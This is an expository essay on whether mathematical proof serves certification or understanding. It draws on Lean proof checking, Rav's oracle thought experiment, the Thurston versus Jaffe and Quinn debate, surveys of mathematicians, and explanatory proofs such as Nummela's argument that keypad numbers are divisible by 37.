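# Understanding versus certification as the purpose of mathematical proof

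## What a proof can do besides show that a theorem is true

A proof is an argument that a statement follows from assumptions mathematicians already accept, and a theorem is a statement that has a proof. A proof can certify that the theorem is true, and it can help people understand why. For most of history the same text had to do both, because people could check a proof only by reading and following it. Computer programs can now check proofs without a human reader. In 2026 AI systems produced proofs of famous theorems, and computers certified them before any person could explain them. This made an old disagreement about the purpose of proof a practical one. The geometer William Thurston had argued in 1994 that mathematicians' real goal is understanding.

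### Informal and formal proofs

Nearly every proof in a journal or a textbook is an informal proof. Its author writes it for people, in ordinary language mixed with symbols, and skips whatever a trained reader can supply. The logician Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives an example that goes back to Diophantus, who wrote on arithmetic in Greek antiquity. The number 5 is a sum of two squares (2² + 1²), and so is 13 (3² + 2²). Their product, 65, is one too: 7² + 4². This always happens. If x = a² + b² and y = c² + d², multiply out, then subtract 2abcd in one place and add it back in another, and the result is

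xy = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone who knows school algebra can check this in a minute, but the reader has to supply several unstated facts: that the order of multiplication makes no difference, that brackets expand in the usual way, and that ac − bd is a whole number if a, b, c and d are.

A formal proof leaves none of this to the reader, because its author writes out every step in a precise logical language so that a program can check it. In 1879 Gottlob Frege published the first language expressive enough for such proofs, and Whitehead and Russell later rebuilt large parts of mathematics from stated logical principles in three volumes. Formal proofs are very long, and one wrong step makes the whole proof invalid.

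According to what philosophers call the Standard View, an informal proof is correct if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that this gets the dependence backwards. On their account, good arguments fit formal systems because logicians designed those systems to fit arguments mathematicians already accepted, and the fit is not what makes the arguments good. Both sides expect a sound informal proof to have a formal counterpart, but they disagree about whether the counterpart helps explain why mathematicians want proofs.

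Avigad raises a puzzle for the Standard View. If formal proofs are so long and fragile, how can someone who has read four pages of prose be confident that one exists? His answer is that readers become confident by understanding the argument, not by running a formal check in their heads. If he is right, understanding has been the main way people certify proofs.

Proof has been a fallible way to show that theorems are true. In *The Role and Function of Proof with Sketchpad*, the mathematics educator Michael de Villiers (1999) repeats a remark by a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* that about half the proofs published there were incomplete or contained errors, although the theorems were essentially true. This is one editor's impression, not a careful count. Still, it agrees with Avigad's picture, since people who understood their subject mostly reached true conclusions even where the written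 steps failed. It is also a fair argument for having a machine check the steps.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is software that people or AI systems use to write and check formal proofs. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. The fact about sums of squares is simple enough to follow through the whole process.

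1. Someone writes the statement in Lean's language: for all integers a, b, c and d, the product on the left equals the sum of squares on the right. Terms such as "integer" need exact definitions, which usually come from Mathlib, the shared, human-reviewed library of definitions and theorems in Lean. Mathematicians call this rewriting formalization.
2. Someone supplies a proof. Authors seldom type out every elementary step. They write short commands, known as tactics, and the software expands each command into a full chain of steps. For this identity one command is enough, a tactic that rearranges sums and products by the ordinary rules of algebra.
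3. A small part of the program, the kernel, goes through the expanded proof. At each inference it tests whether one of a fixed set of logical rules allows the step, given the axioms, the definitions and the theorems that have already passed. One bad step and the kernel rejects the proof.

Internally, Lean treats a statement as a type (roughly, a kind of object) and a proof as an object of that type. To check a proof, Lean's kernel computes the object's type and compares it with the statement.

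The system is designed so that trust in the result depends on the kernel, which is short enough for experts to examine closely. A tactic may have bugs, and an AI system may have found its proof by wild guessing, but a correct kernel will reject any faulty proof.

The kernel cannot compare the formal statement with what people meant to prove. A difference between the two is a statement gap, and is easy to introduce. Suppose the author had typed "natural number" instead of "integer". Natural numbers in Lean have no negatives, and the software computes 1 − 2 as 0. The formula is then false, because with a = 1, b = 2, c = 1 and d = 1, the left side is 10 and the right side is 9. The author would discover this mistake because Lean would reject any proof of the false formula. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove would not be caught this way, so a claim that Lean has checked a proof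 needs separate tests.

### Certification and understanding

Certification means establishing by a reliable check that a statement follows from accepted assumptions, whether or not anyone understands why. A proof assistant's kernel can do this, and so can a careful referee. Certification doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich illustrates this in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* by noting that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

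Understanding is harder to define than certification. Here it means being able to say why a theorem holds, see which assumptions matter, and use the reasoning on new problems. This definition follows Avigad, who argues that to understand a piece of mathematics is to have certain abilities. Mathematicians also report a feeling of insight, but this is poor evidence of understanding because people can have it about arguments that turn out to be wrong. A teacher can test a student's abilities by asking them to restate the idea of the proof without the text, identify the key assumption, or adapt the argument to a different case.

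The algebraic proof above about sums of two squares is complete, but Avigad says that it leaves the result mysterious. It doesn't explain why 2abcd should turn up, or why the terms then regroup into two squares. He compares it with a proof that uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is a square root of −1. The norm of such a number is its product with its mirror image a − bi, which equals a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. The other square root of −1 is −i, and a calculation in ordinary arithmetic still holds if i and −i are swapped throughout. The mirror image of a product is therefore the product of the mirror images, and this implies that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. A product of two sums of two squares is therefore a norm, and so a sum of two squares.

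A person who understands the proof by norms can summarize it in a line (sums of two squares are norms, and norms multiply) and identify the fact it depends on, the symmetry between i and −i. She can also adapt it. Replacing i with a square root of −2 gives an equally short proof that a product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² has that form again. The kernel would accept both the algebraic proof and the proof by norms. Henri Poincaré, whom Avigad quotes, observed that most people who study a proof want to know not only that the steps are correct but also "why they are linked together in one order rather than in another".

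De Villiers gives an example from school geometry in which a proof shows which assumption a theorem needs. Joining the midpoints of the sides of a kite, a four-sided figure with two pairs of equal adjacent sides, produces a rectangle. Students who drag the kite's corners around in geometry software soon have no doubt that the inner figure stays a rectangle, but they don't learn why. The proof explains it. A line joining the midpoints of two sides of a triangle is parallel to the third side, so each side of the inner figure is parallel to one of the kite's diagonals. Those diagonals cross at right angles, so the sides of the inner figure do too. The proof doesn't use the kite's equal sides directly, only its perpendicular diagonals, so the result holds for any four-sided figure with perpendicular diagonals. De Villiers doubts that anyone would have found this by testing examples, since people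 would have tried the familiar shapes and stopped.

Certification and understanding are only two items on a longer list. De Villiers counts six purposes of proof and calls the list incomplete:

- verification, or establishing that a statement is true;
- explanation, or insight into why it is true;
- discovery of new results, as with the kite;
- communication of mathematical knowledge, which also exposes an argument to criticism;
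- systematization, the arrangement of known results into a system of axioms, definitions and theorems, which brings hidden assumptions and circular arguments to light;
- intellectual challenge, the satisfaction of having done it.

Certification provides verification. Proof assistants are also good at much of systematization, because the kernel rejects a proof that relies on a hidden assumption. Explanation and the kind of discovery that the kite illustrates both require understanding.

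### Rav's oracle

In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?*, Yehuda Rav (1999) imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA. A mathematician types in any properly formulated problem, and the machine immediately answers "true" or "false", always correctly. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no such machine can exist, but the thought experiment doesn't require one. As Enayat (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, if the sole purpose of proof were to find out what is true, mathematicians could devote themselves to making conjectures and let the machine settle them.

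Rav thought mathematics would end if people no longer searched for proofs, because new concepts and methods, he wrote, are "inextricably bound to the search for and the discovery of proofs". People invent tools because they are stuck on a problem, and the tools remain useful after the problem is solved. Rav called proofs, rather than theorems, "the bearers of mathematical knowledge", an idea that Hanna and Barbeau apply to the classroom in *Proofs as bearers of mathematical knowledge*.

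An obvious reply is that the oracle would be very useful. Nobody would again spend ten years trying to prove something false, and results that depend on a famous conjecture would be settled quickly. A user could also drop a theorem's assumptions one at a time and ask whether it still holds, which is a good part of finding out which assumptions matter.

She could even get proofs. Whether a theorem has a formal proof of at most a million symbols is itself a mathematical question, so the oracle will answer it. The oracle will also tell her whether some such proof begins with a particular symbol. She can run through the alphabet until she finds a first symbol that works, then find a second to follow it, and so on. With an alphabet of a hundred symbols, she needs at most a hundred million questions to get a formal proof that any kernel would accept, though it might well be unreadable. She can't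 use this method to request an argument that would make things clear to a person, because nobody has a mathematical definition of such an argument. The kite shows the same limit in another way, since the oracle would confirm at once that perpendicular diagonals are enough, but only if somebody thought to ask about diagonals.

So Rav seems right that having a verdict, or even a certificate, for every statement would leave out much of what proofs contain. His prediction that this would doom mathematics is much less convincing. As Enayat notes, mathematicians already look for new proofs of known theorems, because a new proof may remove an unnecessary assumption, connect two fields or introduce a technique that works elsewhere. They also want proofs of things they don't seriously doubt. De Villiers quotes two authors who, in 1983, found the heuristic evidence (reasoning that makes a statement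 plausible without proving it) for the then unproved Riemann hypothesis convincing by itself, but still wanted a proof in order to understand why the hypothesis was true. People with these motives would presumably keep working even if they had an oracle. A thought experiment can't settle whether enough of them would, with no uncertainty to drive them and perhaps less credit to win.

Rav's argument also should not make verification look trivial. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014), whose title deliberately echoes Rav's, grants that the ideas in a proof often matter more than the theorem, but adds that proofs still have the very important job of convincing the mathematical community. Weatherall and Wolfson go further than Rav and hold that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. That is hard to accept for anyone who needs to know whether a theorem is true,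 because a false theorem that others build on does damage however illuminating its proof was.

Enayat, writing in September 2026, finds the oracle rather modest compared with AI systems, which now propose intermediate steps, translate informal arguments into formal ones and construct substantial parts of proofs. He allows that people may learn new methods from such proofs, which they couldn't do from a list of verdicts. But he expects certified and esoteric proofs to accumulate while human understanding lags far behind.

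### The question

How much that lag matters depends on who is relying on the theorem. Mathematicians commonly use results they have not proved for themselves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* (2026) points out, and nobody can personally verify everything a new paper rests on. The Simons Foundation calls this a "trust bottleneck". A researcher who needs one lemma from a distant field loses little if its proof is opaque, and gains a lot if a kernel has checked it. The certificate is nearly useless to a researcher who hopes to apply the proof's method to her own problem. It is much less clear what someone needs when she has to decide whether to act on the output of an AI prover that is better at mathematics than she is, and perhaps to correct it. When a proof offers certification without understanding, or the reverse, which one matters, to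 whom and for what? And can people oversee an AI system, meaning judge, direct and correct what it does, if they can check its output but do not understand it?

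## Thurston's experience with two fields of geometry

Thurston wrote his 1994 essay because two colleagues had criticized him in print. In *Theoretical Mathematics*, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn (1993) complained that mathematicians in several fields were presenting intuitive, partly proved work as if it were finished. They compared mathematics with physics, where some people propose theories and others test them by experiment. They likened conjectures and outlines of proofs to theory, and rigorous proof to experiment. They accepted such speculation but wanted authors to label it, writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show". They also wanted whoever eventually supplied the proof to get a major share of the credit.

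Jaffe and Quinn were concerned partly about reliability, since researchers who can't trust the literature have to spend their time rechecking it. They were also concerned about credit. If a famous mathematician claims a theorem but publishes only a sketch of the proof, whoever fills in the details gets little credit for a lot of work, because mathematicians don't usually reward anyone for proving a theorem already credited to someone else. The gap then stays open, and nobody can safely build on the result. Jaffe and Quinn called the outcome a dead area. They thought Henri Poincaré's early papers on topology, the study of shapes that may stretch but not tear, had produced one. Thurston was one of their contemporary examples. He had announced a large theorem about three-dimensional spaces without ever fully publishing the proof, and for many investigators, they wrote, it "became a roadblock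 rather than an inspiration".

### Thurston's reply

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, Thurston (1994) asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and admitted that this was a leading question. He spent little time on rules for publication and thought Jaffe and Quinn had started from the wrong question. In his view, asking how mathematicians prove theorems assumes that there is one settled practice of proof and that progress consists of theorems. His first evidence was that people new to computers may print out the first 10,000 prime numbers, then find they have no use for the list because they wanted understanding, not answers. He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem also reflected a desire for understanding.

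He then described, as a caricature, what he called the definition-theorem-proof model, in which mathematicians start with a few structures and axioms and a stock of precise questions about them, then look for chains of deductions that answer the questions. Thurston objected that the model doesn't explain where the questions come from. Jaffe and Quinn had in effect added speculation as a source of questions, but he thought this still left out the purpose of doing mathematics. He proposed to measure mathematicians' success by whether their work helps people think more clearly and effectively about mathematics, rather than by how many theorems they produce.

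Thurston found it hard to say what understanding is, and he approached it through the derivative. He listed seven ways of thinking about the derivative and said there was no reason for the list ever to stop. Take the function x² at x = 3, where the derivative is 6. A student may get the 6 from a rule for manipulating symbols (the derivative of x² is 2x). She may picture the line that touches the curve at that point, which rises 6 units for each unit it runs. If x is a time and x² a distance, 6 is the speed at that instant. She may also think of 6 as the slope that gives the best straight-line approximation nearby, which estimates 3.01² as 9 + 6 × 0.01 = 9.06, close to the exact value of 9.0601.

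These conceptions give the same answer but are useful for different things. A student who knows only the symbolic rule cannot apply it to a table of measurements without a formula. Thurston remembered absorbing each conception separately, with considerable effort, and then having to reconcile it with the others. He said the differences start to disappear once someone translates the ideas into exact formal definitions. Two people can therefore know the same definition and accept the same proofs while one can do far more with the concept.

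For much the same reason, Thurston thought papers were a poor way to pass on ideas. Within a subfield, he said, one expert can often explain the solution of a significant problem to another in minutes. Explaining it to an audience of specialists takes an hour's talk, and the paper runs to 15 or 20 pages that take them hours or days to read. Face to face, people draw, gesture and interrupt, so the speaker can focus on what the listener is missing. An author has to turn the idea into symbols and logic, and readers have to turn it back. Thurston read papers in his own field by looking for the thought between the lines, and often felt he could write out the details more easily than he could follow the author's version. He compared the full text to a 16-page toaster manual, which someone who already understands toasters may never open, but readers from another field lack the knowledge that lets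 experts skip the details.

Thurston thought that mathematical knowledge resided mainly in communities of people, with documents in a supporting role. As a graduate student he had been suspicious of how freely mathematicians relied on results with no complete written source, until he found that he could ask someone and get an explanation. He thought people were not very good at checking formal correctness but were good at sensing where an argument was weak, and he credited the reliability of mathematics to careful, critical thinking about ideas. In 1994 he considered formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant", but he called the work of formalizing mathematics very worthwhile and predicted that interactive programs for it would be part of a mathematician's ordinary equipment before many years passed.

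### Foliations and three-dimensional manifolds

Thurston supported this view with two episodes from his career. As a graduate student he worked on foliations, which are ways of filling a space with thin layers that lie side by side like the pages of a closed book, though the layers may bend and spiral. In this then-fashionable subject, he quickly proved a series of striking theorems, including one that tells exactly which manifolds (spaces that look like ordinary flat space near each point) have a foliation. He published at least the most important results. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field and graduate students had stopped studying it. Mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of foliations because Thurston was cleaning the subject out. Some people told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

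He thought that interesting questions remained. He blamed his papers, which relied on background that he had picked up from other people and that had no standard written form. They also contained remarks that mystified most readers, such as that a certain invariant "measures the helical wobble of a foliation". He had also assumed that his colleagues wanted only a collection of proved theorems to apply to further questions, when they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed theorems of their own to prove to advance their careers. Although the theorems were still in print and still true, he thought that by 1994 few mathematicians understood anything close to what the experts had known when the field was busy.

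Thurston later studied three-dimensional manifolds, spaces that look like ordinary space near every point but may close up on themselves, much as the Earth's surface looks flat from nearby but is a sphere. He came to believe that one can cut any such manifold into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries, a claim known as the geometrization conjecture. It includes Poincaré's 1904 conjecture that the three-dimensional sphere is the only finite, unbounded three-dimensional manifold in which every loop can shrink to a point. Two or three years after proposing geometrization, Thurston proved it for a large class called Haken manifolds, and this was the theorem that Jaffe and Quinn complained about.

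Hardly anyone had the background to follow Thurston's proof, which drew on about ten different theories. Most topologists regarded the central one, hyperbolic geometry, as an obscure side branch. At a workshop at Bowdoin College in 1980, Thurston found that he could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes, while the analysts would have needed an hour's lecture first. Other parts were quick to explain to the analysts but not to the topologists, and for many parts nobody there had the background.

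This time Thurston worked on the background. He wrote notes for his graduate course and tried to put his real thoughts into them. Every couple of months he sent a new batch to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. People in many places worked through the notes in seminars, and typically reported that they were beautiful but that the details of some section had taken three weeks to work out. He published definitions and ways of thinking, but was slow to publish proofs, even of results he could prove. That left theorems for others to find, and some people found new proofs of his result for Haken manifolds, which led to further mathematics. By 1994 many mathematicians could work with the concepts, and the field was thriving. Thurston concluded that they had needed to learn his ways of thinking more than his proof.

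### Objections and replies

This evidence is suggestive but thin. Both stories come from one exceptionally gifted mathematician's account of his own career, and he changed several things at once between them. In three-dimensional manifolds he explained far more than he had in foliations, and he also left far more for others to prove. If people came mainly for the unclaimed theorems, the field's growth is weaker evidence about understanding than he suggests. Jaffe and Quinn also use credit to explain dead areas, so the two sides partly agree here. Geometrization also gave newcomers a major open conjecture to work on, whereas his classification theorem for foliations had answered perhaps the most attractive question in that field.

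Not everyone saw the second episode as a success. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (Atiyah et al., 1994), a collection of replies to Jaffe and Quinn in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, Armand Borel thought that the lack of solid proofs had probably harmed Thurston's program. Thurston reported that his papers with the substance of the proof drew almost no feedback, and that few people worked through the harder parts of the notes until much later. Still, research in the area continued, although Jaffe and Quinn's theory implies that a big claim with an incomplete published proof should have stopped it. Thurston had published 24 open questions about the subject in 1982, and mathematicians had answered nearly all of them by 2012.

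Thurston wanted clearer and simpler proofs so that any weakness would be easy to detect, and he denied wanting weaker standards. He never claimed that understanding could replace certification, and he granted that people sometimes need a validated result just to quote and rely on. Mathematicians had used his theorem about Haken manifolds in this way from early on. Most of them had neither a complete written proof nor a grasp of the argument, so they relied on partial documentation, their experience of him, and the word of the few experts to whom he had explained the proof at length.

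In *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised the essay but said that Thurston had described the understanding a teacher might want for students, which is enough to appreciate a subject but usually not enough to apply or develop it. They agreed that research papers are a bad introduction, but thought people need them for full mastery. They also warned him against generalizing from himself. Someone of his ability might learn enough from conversation, but most people who use mathematics depend on the literature, especially if they work far from the main centres or come a generation later. This is a strong objection, because Thurston's remedy for unreadable papers was largely access to other people. His mailing list reached many more readers than a seminar could, but it couldn't reach the next generation. His foliation papers survived, but by his account very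 few people could still make full use of them.

The two sides also drew opposite lessons from Andrew Wiles's announcement of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Thurston noted that experts soon believed the proof because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied in December that the details were still inconclusive, and that written documents "really are primary". The proof did have a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994 by replacing the faulty step. The experts had been right about the theorem and most of the strategy, but they had trusted the main ideas without detecting the gap.

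In another reply, Atiyah agreed that authors should separate proved results from heuristic ones, but thought that new fields need a period of loose, adventurous work. He noted that W. V. D. Hodge's proof of his theory of harmonic forms was faulty, and that better analysts supplied correct proofs, but Hodge kept the credit because the idea was his. René Thom held that it is unethical for researchers to use a result whose proof they don't understand, except to disprove it, a rule few mathematicians could follow. Morris Hirsch liked to read short announcements of results outside his own field. Knowing he would never read the full proofs, he wanted a clear statement, some indication of the method and independent reassurance that the result was correct.

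Albert Schwarz, a mathematical physicist, gave an example of a proof whose main contribution was not certainty. Carl Friedrich Gauss calculated the length of a certain curve and found that it agreed very closely with a kind of average of two numbers. He could have made a coincidence as improbable as he liked by computing more digits, but he looked for a proof instead. In finding one, he discovered properties of elliptic functions that Schwarz considered much more interesting than the original equality.

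### Perelman's proof of geometrization

Grigori Perelman proved the full geometrization conjecture, and with it the Poincaré conjecture, in three papers posted online in 2002 and 2003. Thurston had thought it unlikely that a general proof would simply extend his own argument, and Perelman instead used Ricci flow, which Richard Hamilton had introduced two decades earlier. This process evens out the curvature of a space somewhat as heat spreads through a metal bar, and Perelman showed how to deal with the places where the process breaks down.

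The papers were terse and left many details to the reader. Perelman lectured on them in the United States in 2003 and answered questions, but he never submitted them to a journal. Specialists worked through them in seminars, and three pairs of mathematicians (Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, John Morgan and Gang Tian, and Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu) wrote detailed accounts, each hundreds of pages long. By 2006 experts had broadly accepted the proof, and geometers went on to use its methods on other problems.

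Mathematicians certified Perelman's proof by coming to understand it, and they could do so because Hamilton and others had already built a community that knew Ricci flow. This fits Thurston's account well. But Jaffe and Quinn were right that somebody had to write the details down before the wider profession could be sure. Their view of incentives fits the case less well, since three teams wrote out the details even though the main credit was clearly Perelman's. The problem was so famous, though, that it may be a poor guide to what happens with ordinary ones.

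### What mathematicians report about proofs

Thurston's essay became a standard text, and Terence Tao drew on it in 2026 in discussing AI-written proofs. In *As Thurston Says?*, Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor counted over 900 citations of its various editions, many by philosophers and writers on education. They object to treating it as testimony about mathematicians in general, because Thurston was defending himself against a charge of claiming theorems he hadn't proved, and people of equal standing disagree with him. They argue that, strictly, his case applies when a pioneer's work is so far beyond what any competent reviewer knows that a community must learn the ideas before it can check them. That is a fair description of what happened with three-dimensional manifolds, and it would also fit people given an informal proof by an AI prover whose mathematics had advanced beyond theirs.

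Hanna and Larvor also doubt Thurston's claim that mathematicians have good human processes for checking proofs. They point to Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of two whole numbers and their sum. Mochizuki built a large new theory for it, which few people outside his circle understood, and the number theorist Peter Scholze claimed to have found a gap. According to *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022), publication in a journal didn't settle the matter. Formalization couldn't easily settle it either, because formalizing a proof requires an exceptionally fine grasp of its details. Frank Calegari, another number theorist, wrote in 2017 that having people attest that they had read the argument would not be enough, because "someone has to be able to explain it".

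Surveys are a better guide to the profession than quotations from its famous members. In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Mejía-Ramos and Weber (2014) surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments, who reported that they commonly read published proofs for insight rather than to check them. They often left certification to the referees, and 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof was correct because it had appeared in an academic journal. However, the sample leaned towards junior people, and more than half had never refereed a paper.

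Dreher and Heinze (2018), in *Mathematicians' Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs*, surveyed a more senior group, 243 people who had attended workshops at the Oberwolfach research institute in Germany. They asked on what grounds the mathematicians accept a theorem in their daily work. Checking the proof oneself, step by step, got the most agreement. Partial checking, publication in a refereed journal and checking by many other mathematicians got moderate agreement, journal publication the least of the three. A minority rejected everything except their own full check. Respondents who had refereed papers trusted journals less than those who had not. These are self-reports, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

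Mathematicians don't always agree about what makes a proof good, or about whether one is valid. Hanna and Larvor describe an experiment in which 109 mathematicians judged a short calculus proof; 27% called it valid and 73% invalid. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, asked 112 mathematicians to rate one proof for beauty, intricacy, precision and usefulness. The proof came from a book of famously elegant proofs, but most of the mathematicians rated its beauty below the middle of the scale. Weber and Czocher (2019), however, in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians and found a strong consensus that the typical ones were valid. The respondents split over a visual argument and one that relied on a computer, and knew that colleagues might not share their view. Hanna and Larvor also caution against overlooking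 how much mathematicians agree on.

Mathematicians even agree to some extent about which proofs explain. For *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) took nine proofs that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. They showed pairs of these proofs to 38 mathematicians in Auckland and at Rutgers University in New Jersey, and asked which proof in each pair better explained why the fact holds. The researchers then repeatedly split the judges into two random halves and ranked the proofs from each half's choices. The results correlated at about 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People are generally better at comparing two things than at rating one alone, which may be why this study found more agreement than Inglis and Aberdein did.

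The highest-scoring proof was a short one in ordinary prose that rearranges the equation and factors it. Another of the nine used the same argument but set it out in two columns with much more detail, and scored far lower. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the extra detail gets in the way of readers who could supply it themselves. That would support Thurston's complaint about the toaster manual, though it is only one comparison, on school algebra. They also point out that if how well a proof explains depends on what the reader knows, mathematicians should agree less about proofs in more specialized fields.

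## Two proofs of one fact about calculator keys

If mathematicians agree about which proofs explain, those proofs presumably have something in common, and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what it is. In *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, Marc Lange (2016) tests his answer on a fact about calculator keys. This fact has two very different proofs and requires only school algebra, so it is also a convenient test for the rival answers.

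### Sixteen divisions or one line of algebra

The keys 1 to 9 on a calculator form a square, with 7, 8, 9 in the top row, 4, 5, 6 in the middle and 1, 2, 3 at the bottom. Typing the three digits of a row, column or main diagonal, and then the same digits in reverse, gives a six-digit keypad number, such as 123321 from the bottom row. There are eight such lines, and each can start from either end, so there are sixteen keypad numbers. All of them are divisible by 37.

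One way to prove this is to do the divisions.

| Keys | Number | Divided by 37 | From the other end | Divided by 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 123321 | 3333 | 321123 | 8679 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 456654 | 12342 | 654456 | 17688 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 789987 | 21351 | 987789 | 26697 |
| 1, 4, 7 | 147741 | 3993 | 741147 | 20031 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 258852 | 6996 | 852258 | 23034 |
| 3, 6, 9 | 369963 | 9999 | 963369 | 26037 |
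| 1, 5, 9 | 159951 | 4323 | 951159 | 25707 |
| 3, 5, 7 | 357753 | 9669 | 753357 | 20361 |

Every quotient is a whole number, so this is a complete proof, and a proof assistant's kernel would accept it. But a reader who works through the table may be more puzzled than before, because no row has a visible connection to the next.

The puzzle first appeared as an unsigned note in *The Mathematical Gazette* in December 1986. Eric Nummela, in *No coincidence*, a letter to the same journal, answered it with a few lines of algebra. On the keypad, moving one key to the right adds 1 and moving one key up adds 3, so the digits along any straight line rise or fall in equal steps. Call the first digit a and the step d, which is negative if the digits fall. The six digits are then a, a + d, a + 2d, a + 2d, a + d and a, and the number they form is

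100,000a + 10,000(a + d) + 1,000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a.

Collecting the a's and the d's gives 111,111a + 12,210d, which equals 1221(91a + 10d). Since 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37, the number is divisible by 37, whichever line it came from.

This argument uses the keypad only in its first step. The digits 1, 3 and 5 don't lie on a line of the pad, but they go up in equal steps, so 135531, which equals 1221 × 111, must also be divisible by 37. The table of sixteen divisions gives no reason to try 135531 next rather than 136631, which leaves a remainder of 27.

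Extending the algebra slightly shows that a six-digit number of the form abccba is divisible by 37 exactly when a, b and c go in equal steps. If c differs by e from the value that would make the steps equal, the number differs by 1,100e from a multiple of 37, because c is both the thousands and the hundreds digit. The number is then divisible by 37 only if 37 divides e, since 37 is prime and doesn't divide 1,100. But e is between −18 and 18, so it must be 0. There are 45 numbers of this form with equal steps, and sixteen of them come from lines on the keypad. The keypad matters only because its lines have equal steps, much as the kite in de Villiers's example matters only because its diagonals are perpendicular.

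The algebra is also shorter than the table, but length can't be the whole difference between them. If the puzzle had concerned only two numbers, two divisions would have been quicker than the algebra but still wouldn't have explained why the result holds. A proof can leave its readers without a reason even when it has far fewer cases than the computer proof of the four-colour theorem.

### Dependence and unification

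Mark Steiner began the recent debate in 1978 by claiming that "mathematicians routinely distinguish proofs that merely demonstrate from proofs which explain". William D'Alessandro, in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, calls Steiner's article the founding document of the subject, though he objects that it led philosophers to look for explanation almost entirely in proofs. Theorems can explain too, as when someone asks why 123321 and 147741 are both multiples of 37 and the general fact about equal steps is a fair answer.

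For Steiner, an explanatory proof makes it evident that the result depends on a characterizing property, one that singles out something in the theorem from other members of its family. A reader who substitutes another member of the family should see the theorem fail, or change in a way she can follow. Mejía Ramos and colleagues recount his example, a proof that √2 is not a fraction. If √2 were a/b, with a and b whole numbers, then a² would equal 2b². The prime factorization of a square contains an even number of 2s, so a² has an even number of them and 2b² has an odd number, and the two can't be equal. The same argument, counting 3s instead of 2s, shows that √3 is not a fraction. It breaks down for √4, as it should, because √4 is 2.

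Nummela's proof does well by this standard. If the digits are changed so that the steps are unequal, the term 1,100e appears and breaks the divisibility. The table does badly because it doesn't identify any property on which the result depends. But 135531 also has equal steps and isn't a keypad number, so strictly the algebra explains the wider theorem about equal steps, and the keypad fact only as a part of it. This is a sensible account of the example, but it means that someone has to find the right theorem before Steiner's test can give the right answer.

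The best-known objection comes from Michael Resnik and David Kushner, who pointed to the intermediate value theorem. A continuous function that is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other must be zero somewhere between. They thought the standard proof of this theorem is explanatory if any proof is. But if one replaces the real numbers with fractions alone, the proof fails and no related theorem replaces the original. For example, the function x² − 2 is negative at 1 and positive at 2, but no fraction makes it zero. Steiner's definition seems to require related theorems that some good explanations don't have.

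Philip Kitcher held that, in both science and mathematics, to explain a fact is to derive it using a pattern of argument from the best overall collection of patterns. The best collection covers the most facts with the fewest patterns and puts the tightest constraints on what counts as fitting them. This seems to favour Nummela, who replaced sixteen calculations with one argument that covers 45 numbers. But "divide by 37 and look at the remainder" is also a single pattern, and it settles the question for every whole number. Kitcher could reply that this pattern is too loose, but the verdict would then depend on how one weighs coverage against tightness.

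Lange presses this objection with an example from geometry. Suppose the two slanting sides of a trapezoid are equal, and we mark two points on each, at matching heights. If we join the upper point on each side to the lower point on the other, the two crossing lines are the same length. If we fold the figure down the middle, each line lands on the other, which explains why. We can also prove this by giving every corner coordinates and calculating both lengths with algebra. That method works for a huge range of theorems in geometry, so there is a strong case for including it in Kitcher's collection, but the calculation never shows that the figure's symmetry is what matters.

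He also objects that Steiner and Kitcher both make a proof's power to explain depend on what other theorems one could prove in a similar way, when a reader can see that Nummela's proof explains just by reading it. This objection is less convincing, because part of what a reader sees in Nummela's letter is that the argument would work for other digits.

### What is striking about the result

Lange first proposed in *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014) that people ask why a theorem holds only when some feature of the result stands out, such as its symmetry, its simplicity or the fact that it covers every case. On his account, an explanatory proof derives the result from a similar feature of the set-up. If nothing about the result stands out, there is no difference between explaining it and merely proving it. His example is a routine integral, of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3, where nobody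 wonders why the answer is 4.

The keypad fact is striking because it holds for all sixteen numbers. Nummela traces this to another property that all sixteen have because they are keypad numbers. The table checks each number separately, which makes their agreement look like a coincidence.

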